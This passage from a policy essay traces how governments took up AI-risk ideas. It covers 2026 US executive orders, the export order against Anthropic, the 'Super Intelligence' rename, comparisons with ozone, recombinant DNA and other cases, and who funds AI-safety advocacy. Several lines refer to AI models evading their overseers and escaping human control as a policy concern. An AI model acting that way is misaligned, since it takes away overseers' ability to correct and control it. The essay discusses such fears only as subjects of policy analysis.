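2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether its model counts.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
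5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. All of this is voluntary, and Trump added a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's. It also sees a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. Trump's order does not address bias or models that evade their overseers. A memorandum three days later did ask that AI systems used for national security be "steerable, and controllable", but military commanders would want that whether or not they accepted Bostrom's ideas.

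The fear of dangerous abilities thus outlasted the order that first acted on it, but nothing in June replaced the fairness tasks. I suspect this has little to do with which argument is better. By 2026 models could help people break into computer systems, so a government that put national strength first had its own reasons to look at them before release.

### The action against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and did so. Customers regained access on 1 July, according to the legal website Lawfare.

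The government did not publish its letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Anthropic said the letter cited "national security authorities". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed only that the Commerce Department had sent it. The Congressional Research Service mentions the model's advanced cyber capabilities, which suggests that officials were worried about hacking. We can infer little about officials' motives from the ban on foreigners, because export controls govern who receives American technology, including foreigners inside the United States.

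Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't very frightened by the model and wanted to punish Anthropic, which they had been feuding with for almost a year. Anthropic had insisted on limits to the military use of Claude, and the government had called the company a supply-chain risk.

The feud does not seem to be the full explanation, since officials were evidently willing to hold back OpenAI's models too. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The feud may still explain why the government issued an order to Anthropic but a request to OpenAI.

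Critics on the right and left concluded that the United States now licensed AI models in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had predicted this when Trump signed the June order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, called the scheme "voluntary" in name only. An analysis in Just Security, however, argued that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system because the June order invokes no statute that would allow one.

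These views are compatible, because a company that needs the government's goodwill may obey a request that no court would enforce, in which case no court rules on the question.

The American government held these models back without a published test, and it could use the same power against a dangerous model or an unpopular company. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

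### The unpublished framework

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that they had finished but gave no details of the scheme, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies were to discuss it at the White House the next day. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

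Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a published list of hacking tests would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass. Secrecy about how officials choose the trusted partners, who get the most capable models before their competitors do, is much harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes published criteria for partners. It also objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and judges which models meet it, and suggests that federally funded research centres carry out independent assessments.

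In July, the Congressional Research Service raised a more basic problem, which is that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a big developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. Outsiders can't tell whether the final version addresses either gap, or whether officials test for anything besides hacking. This makes the scheme hard to place on the scale of uptake. It is clearly more than a mention, but outsiders can't tell which argument the government has taken up.

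### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites and reports, as far as the law permits. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

Trump's order ties the term "super intelligence" to the definition in the 2021 statute, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). That definition differs from Bostrom's and is broad enough to cover a junk-mail filter. Dickey also concludes in *AI by any other name* that the legal definitions haven't changed for now.

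Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress, including possible changes to the statute. The deadline was 28 November, but a proposal has no legal effect unless Congress enacts it.

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations the week before the order that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on his social network, in which 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". His reasons for the change had nothing to do with losing control of machines. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

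| White House text | The word | Losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Report of October 2016 | In Bostrom's sense | Discussed, then set aside |
| Order of October 2023 | Absent | One of three named dangers, with a duty to report tests |
| Order of June 2026 | Absent | Absent |
| Order of September 2026 | Official name for all AI | No measure; the instructions concern terms and definitions |

Trump's September order adopted the word without the argument behind it. If "superior intelligence" had won the poll, agencies would have the same duties, except that they would use a different word. Biden's order did not use the word, but it adopted part of the argument, the evasion of human control. That idea had only somewhat more effect. Without it, the 10²⁶ threshold would have covered the same models, and companies would have had one less subject to report on.

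The new name may make Bostrom's argument harder to state, because a federal official who wants to warn about superintelligence in his sense now needs another word for it. It will also make word counts harder to interpret. Schiff found general AI almost absent from federal documents up to 2020, but anyone who repeats his search on documents from 2027 could find "super intelligence" in many that have nothing to do with Bostrom's idea.

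### The company accord

Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology leaders signed a separate accord at the White House on the same day. Stanciuc lists the signatories as Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

*Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary framework for the companies to regulate themselves. Trump praised it as "morally binding", according to a Deadline headline that Political Wire reproduces. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to promote the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

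Musk called for regulatory oversight in 2014, and Amodei signed the statement on extinction risk from AI in 2023. Both later signed a promise that no court could enforce, although Anthropic, Amodei's company, had asked for a statutory process three months earlier.

Only Congress can provide one. In July the Congressional Research Service described two proposals that would go further than any of these orders. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain AI models before anyone uses them. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act sets out security testing for the most advanced models.

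## How the speed compares with that of other ideas

The EU adopted its rules for the most capable AI models ten years after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. By comparison, the US government put controls on gene splicing in the 1970s, two years after scientists publicly asked for them, but it took 25 years to make the search for dangerous asteroids a legal duty.

Most of the ideas below have two starting points. The early start is a statement of the idea that few people noticed at the time, and the late start is the book, article or campaign that made it famous. For superintelligence, these are Good's 1965 paper and Bostrom's 2014 book. For AI ethics principles, they are Parker's 1968 rules and the 2016 ProPublica investigation.

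### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have spliced together from different organisms. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the controversy about it to 28 June 1971, when Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University. Berg was preparing to join genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters to genes from bacteria. Pollack told him that the spliced genes might end up in bacteria that live in the human gut. Berg put off the riskiest part of the work that autumn.

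The worry became public two years later. At a conference in June 1973, researchers learned that a new enzyme made it easy to join DNA from different sources. The next morning, after about half an hour, those still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up a committee. NIH set one up that October.

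About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, the conference centre where the Future of Life Institute held a meeting on AI in 2017. They agreed, with four or five votes against, to resume most recombinant DNA research under safeguards. The day after the meeting ended, an NIH committee adopted their provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

The full guidelines followed in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they matched each type of experiment to two kinds of protection, one from the building and one from the organism. The buildings ranged from an ordinary laboratory to one with airlocks and showers. For riskier work, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

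Congress never turned any of this into law. NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money, so the guidelines bound researchers in roughly the way an employer's rules do. The government had acted quickly on a warning that proved exaggerated. Within a few years researchers found the dangers to be minimal, and NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978.

### The ozone layer

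In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They argued that CFCs drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so each CFC molecule can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

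The US government created a task force in January 1975 and had an official position by June. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975) called the gases "a legitimate cause for concern" and said it would seem necessary to restrict them unless new evidence removed that concern. The task force acknowledged that no measurements had confirmed the loss of ozone. The best estimates of the loss so far were 0.5 to 1 per cent, possibly 2, which was smaller than natural variation. Ozone would have to fall by 5 to 10 per cent and stay down for several years before anyone could confidently attribute the loss to human activity. By then much more damage would be unavoidable, because ozone would keep falling for about a decade after the last release and might take a century or more to recover.

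Bostrom's argument puts a government in a similar position, but the chemists had more evidence. They had already found CFCs in the atmosphere in about the amounts factories had released.

The academy of sciences reported in September 1976 that the government would probably have to cut aerosol uses of CFCs eventually, but that a two-year delay would do no serious harm. Federal agencies still began announcing plans for a phase-out within a month, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*. In March 1978 they banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The ban took effect in steps from 15 October, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). Refrigerators could still use CFCs.

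The rest of the world took much longer. Representatives of 32 countries adopted a research plan in March 1977, according to NOAA's *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*. Progress was then slow and difficult, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40*, because estimates of the damage varied widely from year to year and opponents used the variation to cast doubt on the whole theory. Twenty countries signed a convention in Vienna in 1985, in which they promised only "appropriate measures". EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* says that attempts to control production made little progress until scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that year. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving production of certain CFCs by 1998. It took effect on 1 January 1989, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

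The first national ban came four years after the ozone paper and the treaty came 13 years after it, so anyone comparing AI with ozone has to say which of the two they are using.

### Climate change and asteroids

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out the basic principles of man-made climate change in 1896. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) recounts how he later told general readers that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth's surface by 4 degrees. He expected industry to make a noticeable difference within a few centuries, and he looked forward to the milder weather. Good similarly looked forward to the machine he described in 1965.

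President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned him about carbon dioxide in a report of November 1965, 69 years after Arrhenius's paper. The subject became famous in June 1988, when James Hansen of NASA told a US Senate committee that the warming had begun. Later that year two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the UN General Assembly called climate change a common concern of mankind. Rich countries accepted the first binding limits on their emissions in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which entered into force in February 2005. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

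Governments were also slow to act on asteroids, although no industry caused the danger. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In 1990 a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA to study the hazard. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years, and opened an office to run the search. In December 2005 Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which required NASA to extend the search to objects as small as 140 metres across. The law binds only NASA, so Congress didn't have to restrict any company.

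### Three ethical ideas

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat patients as dead once their brains have permanently stopped working. The state of Kansas accepted this in 1970, and Finland did in 1971.

The judges at Nuremberg set out rules for experiments on people in 1947. Henry Beecher, an American anaesthetist, described 22 ethically dubious medical studies in June 1966. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, 27 years after the Nuremberg rules.

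The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham asked in 1789 whether animals can suffer, and Peter Singer made the question famous with *Animal Liberation* in 1975. In 1997, EU governments signed the Amsterdam Treaty, which took effect in 1999 and included a protocol recognising animals as sentient beings.

### Nanotechnology, which governments heard about and dismissed

The ideas discussed so far all led to a rule of some kind, so looking only at them makes governments seem more responsive than they are. Two other ideas did not lead to any rule.

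Eric Drexler, an American engineer, predicted in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people would build machines small enough to assemble things atom by atom. He warned that some might copy themselves and, if they escaped, might outcompete plants and bacteria and turn the living world to dust. People called this "grey goo". In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a far larger audience with an essay in *Wired* magazine.

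The idea of self-replicating nanomachines did reach governments. In the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of December 2003, the US Congress asked for a study that would cover them. The same month, Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, published an angry exchange about whether such machines were possible. Stix and Maas write that the exchange "cemented an oversimplified caricature of the field". In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, reporting to the British government, said they had seen no evidence that the machines were possible. They told ministers to worry instead about whether tiny manufactured particles are toxic.

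No government did more than mention grey goo. After the White House report of 2016, superintelligence had also received little more than a mention. There was little reason that year to expect governments to treat the two ideas differently later.

### Autonomous weapons, which governments discussed for 13 years

Concern about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding, was at first more successful than Drexler's warning. According to Belfield, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has roots going back to at least 2004 and formally launched in early 2013. Before the end of that year, countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, had agreed to discuss the subject. *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists informal meetings of experts from 2014,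 a formal expert group from 2016 and 11 non-binding principles in 2019. In 2021 the group met for 20 days but adopted no substantive report.

In 2020 Belfield reasonably thought the campaign's prospects looked similar to those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions at the same stage, but the comparison now looks weak. Campaigners against landmines organised in 1992 and had a treaty five years later, because sympathetic governments left the UN forum and negotiated among themselves.

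The countries kept negotiating within the weapons convention, whose rules require all 128 of them to agree. On 21 November 2026 they gave the expert group two years to draft an international instrument but postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding text or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report.

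The US Defense Department's 2012 directive shows that a government may restrain its own officials long before it accepts a treaty, but the directive binds only the department.

### The lags side by side

Each cell in the table gives the year a government or international body reached the stage, followed by the lag in years from the early start and from the late start. Ideas that were famous from their first publication have one start and one lag. A dash means governments skipped the stage or it has no clear date.

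| Idea and starting points | Mention | Official position | Institution | Binding rule | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence (1965 / 2014) | 2016: 51 / 2 | 2021: 56 / 7 | 2023: 58 / 9 | 2024: 59 / 10 | 2025: 60 / 11 |
| AI ethics principles (1968 / 2016) | 2016: 48 / 0 | 2019: 51 / 3 | 2017: 49 / 1 | 2024: 56 / 8 | 2025: 57 / 9 |
| Recombinant DNA, US (1971 / 1974) | 1974: 3 / 0 | 1975: 4 / 1 | 1974: 3 / 0 | 1976: 5 / 2 | 1976: 5 / 2 |
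| Ozone, US (1974) | 1975: 1 | 1975: 1 | 1975: 1 | 1978: 4 | 1978: 4 |
| Ozone, worldwide (1974) | 1975: 1 | 1977: 3 | 1977: 3 | 1987: 13 | 1989: 15 |
| Climate change (1896 / 1988) | 1965: 69 / – | 1988: 92 / 0 | 1988: 92 / 0 | 1997: 101 / 9 | 2005: 109 / 17 |
| Asteroid impact (1980) | 1990: 10 | 1998: 18 | 1998: 18 | 2005: 25 | 2005: 25 |
| Brain death (1968) | – | – | – | 1971: 3 | 1971: 3 |
| Research ethics (1947 / 1966) | 1966: 19 / 0 | 1966: 19 / 0 | 1974: 27 / 8 | 1974: 27 / 8 | 1974: 27 / 8 |
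| Animal sentience (1789 / 1975) | – | 1997: 208 / 22 | – | 1997: 208 / 22 | 1999: 210 / 24 |
| Nanotechnology (1986 / 2000) | 2003: 17 / 3 | None | None | None | None |
| Autonomous weapons (2004 / 2013) | 2013: 9 / 0 | 2019: 15 / 6 | 2016: 12 / 3 | None | None |

The dates for superintelligence are those of the White House report, the British AI strategy, Britain's safety institute, the adoption of the EU's rules for the most capable models, and the day the first duties under those rules took effect. The dates for AI ethics are those of the G7 technology ministers' meeting, the OECD principles, the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (which Belfield dates to November 2017), the adoption of the AI Act, and the day its first bans took effect. The 1975 mention for worldwide ozone policy is a decision by the governing council of UNEP, the UN's environment programme, to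 back work on risks to the ozone layer.

Measured from their late starting dates, the AI ideas did not move unusually fast overall. *Superintelligence* got its first government mention after two years, which is ordinary. Gene splicing, ozone and autonomous weapons were each mentioned within about a year. Governments were slow to take an official position on AI risk and to set up an institution for it. The NIH had a committee on gene splicing three months after Berg's letter, while the British institute came nine years after Bostrom's book. AI ethics got an institution quickly and official positions at about average speed. Both AI ideas led to binding rules at an ordinary speed, well behind gene splicing and the American spray-can ban, about level with research ethics and climate change, and far ahead of asteroids.

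The late stages went faster. One way to see this is to measure the time from the first official position to the first binding rule, which avoids any argument about whether the idea began with Good or Bostrom.

| Idea | From official position to binding rule |
|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1 year |
| Superintelligence | 3 years |
| Ozone, US | 3 years |
| AI ethics principles | 5 years |
| Asteroid impact | 7 years |
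| Climate change | 9 years |
| Ozone, worldwide | 10 years |
| Autonomous weapons | No rule after 7 years |

Superintelligence ties with the spray-can ban by this measure, and people have some reason to remember 2023 as a rush. But the measure overstates AI's speed because it combines Britain's position with the EU's rule, whereas the American government took both the position and the decision on CFCs. Britain went from a position to an institute in two years but did not pass a law. The EU's rule also addressed only part of Bostrom's argument.

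### How the ranking moves with the starting point

Nine of these ideas ended in a binding rule. The next table ranks the two AI ideas among the nine by how long they took to reach that rule, with 1st the fastest. It uses the American date for ozone. If an idea has only one start date, the table uses that date throughout.

| Start for the AI idea | Start for the other ideas | Superintelligence | AI ethics principles |
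|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Late | 7th | Joint 4th |
| Early | Early | 7th | 6th |
| Late | Early | 4th | 4th |
| Early | Late | 9th | 9th |

Superintelligence ranks seventh whether the lags for all the ideas are measured from early starting points or from late ones. Its own lag falls from 59 years to 10 with the later starting point, but the other lags change too. It rises to fourth only if its lag is measured from a bestseller while that of climate change is measured from Arrhenius, and it falls to last only if it is given an early starting point and the other ideas are given late ones. Most of the striking claims about speed, whether fast or slow, probably come from mixing starting points in this way.

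Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) is a closer match for Bostrom's book than anything in the big table. Carson, an American marine biologist, warned about pesticides, and Beard and Bronson credit her with adding "a crucial policy edge" to older worries about pollution. President John F. Kennedy's science advisers reported on pesticides in May 1963. The government opened the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and banned most uses of DDT in 1972. *Silent Spring* therefore led to a mention after one year, an institution after eight and a rule after ten. The lags for Bostrom's book were two, nine and ten years.

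The match shouldn't carry much weight. It's one book, and a few European countries restricted DDT sooner.

The end points, like the starting points, are a matter of choice. Oregon banned CFCs in spray cans in June 1975, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, so if American states counted, ozone would have a binding rule after one year. Counting states would also shorten the lag for AI ethics, because California passed a law in 2018 that requires some automated accounts to identify themselves. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, would shorten the AI ethics lag too. Counting the duty in Biden's October 2023 order, which Trump later cancelled, would shorten the lag for superintelligence by a year.

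In research ethics, the measured lag can depend heavily on what counts as a rule. In February 1966, four months before Beecher's article appeared, the US Public Health Service began to require ethical review of the studies it paid for. If grant conditions count as binding, as they do here for gene splicing, the lag from his article is negative.

### The choice of cases

A more serious weakness is that whoever chose these ideas knew how they had turned out. Gene splicing and ozone are in the table because they are the standard examples of governments listening to scientists, and almost any other idea looks slow beside them. Nanotechnology and autonomous weapons help to correct this, but they are also well known. The table includes no warnings that officials never noticed, because such warnings left no official text and are very hard to find.

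Writers can unintentionally choose comparisons that favour their conclusion. Stix and Maas, who want the two camps in AI policy to cooperate, describe three earlier technologies. The nanotechnology experts quarrelled and lost influence, while the gene splicers and the scientists who opposed missile defences worked together and succeeded. All three accounts may well be true. However, the campaigners against autonomous weapons have not secured a treaty, even though Belfield judges that they were also fairly united.

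A better test would start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. One candidate is Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), which Beard and Bronson call the first book-length non-fiction work to cover the whole range of possible existential disasters. A researcher could take every danger in it that people might do something about, and record how far governments had taken up each one 10, 20 and 40 years later. Until someone runs a test like this, the speed can be called ordinary only in comparison with ideas that people remember.

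The last column of the big table is also the least settled, because the AI rules are so new. In 1990, three years after signing the Montreal Protocol, governments tightened it to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties two years after adopting the Act, and it has been able to enforce its rules for the most capable models only since August 2026. Those enforcement powers are four months old. Four months after the first step of the American spray-can ban, shops were still legally selling cans containing CFCs.

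## The organisations, money and advisers behind the arguments

By 2023 a foundation had been paying people to work on the superintelligence argument for seven years. Few of the ideas in that comparison ever had such support. AI ethics spread through universities, campaign groups and the staff of technology companies, apparently without any one backer of that size.

### Who paid for work on AI risk

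Money was scarce at first, and MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, relied on a small group of private donors led by the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky feared general AI, but he also helped DeepMind, a company trying to build it, to find funding. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that he introduced Thiel to two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and that Thiel became its first investor.

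Universities made the subject respectable. Oxford housed Bostrom's institute until closing it in April 2024. The same few people were often behind several organisations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found both Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. Critics complained that only a minority of the staff at Bostrom's institute and MIRI had a technical background in AI. That complaint became harder to make in August 2016, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

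The first large sums arrived in 2015. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and he, Thiel, Sam Altman and others later pledged $1 billion to start OpenAI, then a non-profit.

Open Philanthropy was the steadiest funder. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism and gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, started a programme on AI risk in 2016, and by 2023 the foundation had made $330 million in grants for it. In Techdirt's *2023*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who thinks the movement is a cult, counts half a billion dollars from all effective altruist funders since 2014. Her total is consistent with the foundation's own figure, which would be about two-thirds of it. She also says the foundation provided over 90 per cent of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which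 organised the extinction statement.

The foundation spent heavily on policy advice well before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a $55 million grant in January 2019 to launch the centre (CSET), a think tank in Washington. That is a sixth of the $330 million. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, from the couple's foundation, records another $38.92 million. CSET says its total funding then passed $100 million. But CSET studies how new technology affects national security, and someone can value that work without believing that machines might take over.

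After the alarm of 2023, the foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, quickly increased its grants for AI policy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in late 2025, puts the foundation's spending on advanced AI at more than $205 million since January 2024. That is roughly $100 million a year, about ten times the budget of the American government's testing centre. Transformer is well placed to know, because Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

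### Who carried AI ethics

There seems to be no comparable total for AI ethics, partly because so many of the people working on it were paid by universities or companies. Belfield gives dates for the main groups. Researchers studying biased algorithms formed a group on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in December 2014. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League followed in November 2016 and the AI Now Institute a year later. Civil-rights and consumer groups joined in as governments began to draft laws.

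Companies also set up their own bodies. The Partnership on AI, founded in September 2016, grew to more than 90 companies and non-profits, and DeepMind opened an ethics unit in October 2017. People who worked on ethics inside a company depended on its goodwill. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation.

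Ordinary technical staff had more bargaining power because companies found them hard to replace. AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Google employees used this power against Project Maven in 2018, and again that August when they learned of a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine. Two of them wrote that relying on staff to fight each new project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In April 2018, 50 researchers boycotted a leading South Korean institute over its work with an arms company, and the institute soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons.

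In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast transcript, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society says that people doing practical work on fairness and democracy lack the "money and attention and coherence" of their rivals and are "not speaking with one voice". Metcalf is on the ethics side himself, but the known figures don't contradict him.

Yet AI ethics reached an official position two years before AI risk did, so money evidently isn't necessary for an idea to get that far. It may matter more when advocates can't cite anyone who has already been harmed.

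### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding it heavily. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November and his grant fund dissolved. Ahmed recalls asking her co-authors why their work would still matter if the community had disappeared by 2023. Instead the community grew, and their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, was published in *First Monday* in 2024.

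They argue that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and researchers on AI safety have merged into one epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and a policy aim. Their method is descriptive. They looked at how the community recruits people and produces knowledge in four places, which Princeton CITP lists in an announcement of a talk by Ahmed:

- web forums and career advice;
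- forecasts of AI progress;
- research on AI safety;
- prize competitions.

The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. Each step is harmless, but she may never meet anyone who seriously disagrees with her.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the community's members are now so widely spread through companies, universities and policy organisations that they are certain to keep contributing to the global debate about AI. In the podcast, Ahmed calls their influence on the media and policy "extraordinarily effective". She also says that some forum users advised each other not to mention a project's link to effective altruism, and that some professors took Bankman-Fried's grants without asking what the money was meant to promote.

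The study explains well how a small group can come to share so many assumptions, but it doesn't measure the group's effect on any government decision. By design, it also doesn't examine AI ethics in the same way, so it can't show that the safety community is unusually closed. AI ethics has its own conferences, funders and shared assumptions. Ahmed previously worked for AI Now, one of the main AI ethics organisations.

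Much of the community's response to the criticism that it is insular has been to agree. Transformer, which depends on the movement's money, makes nearly the same criticism. It describes how METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, grew out of an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and hired people from the leading AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. Christiano later headed safety at the American government's testing centre. David Krueger, who had the idea for the extinction statement, asked colleagues why they didn't publish in academic journals and conferences. One answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

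Members of the community also defend their habits, saying that researchers had to turn to sympathetic donors because for years most academics avoided the subject and federal agencies were reluctant to fund it. They add that peer review is slow, taking about three months at even the fastest conferences, which Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research compares to three years in other fields.

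This is a fair excuse for publishing quickly, but not for skipping outside checks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is small and one person judged all the papers, but the lack of outside checks is a more useful finding for an official than the fact that the authors know each other.

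### Fellows in Washington

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in and around the American government. For 2022, it offered successful applicants training, a mentor and help finding a full-time post of six or 12 months in a federal office, a congressional office or a think tank. The foundation covered the cost, so a member of Congress could get an adviser on AI or biotechnology without using the office's budget. That year's group cost $2,869,940, according to Open Philanthropy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded by Remco Zwetsloot, has since run a similar programme.

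In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to a summary by Lazzaro (2023). She wrote that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence".

The payments were real but not secret. Open Philanthropy had published the cost of its 2022 programme, along with the names of the fellows and their hosts. Horizon also recruits openly. *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, a notice that Binghamton University posted for its students in July 2026, advertises places for 2027. Effective altruists complained that the coverage made an ordinary grant programme look like a conspiracy.

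Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the better objection that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest, which he called "a conflict of interest". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* also gives Horizon's reply that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it doesn't screen applicants for their views. Horizon may well be right about its screening, but people who already worry about AI risk are more likely to apply, and a fellow who hopes for a career in this small field has reason to stay on good terms with its biggest funder.

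The programme is large for its kind. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on American tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. That averages about $10 million a year, which is close to Metcalf's figure for congressional fellowships, although Horizon also places people in agencies and think tanks. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of the total. Another $14 million came through two organisations that pass on other donors' money, so the filings don't show who originally gave it.

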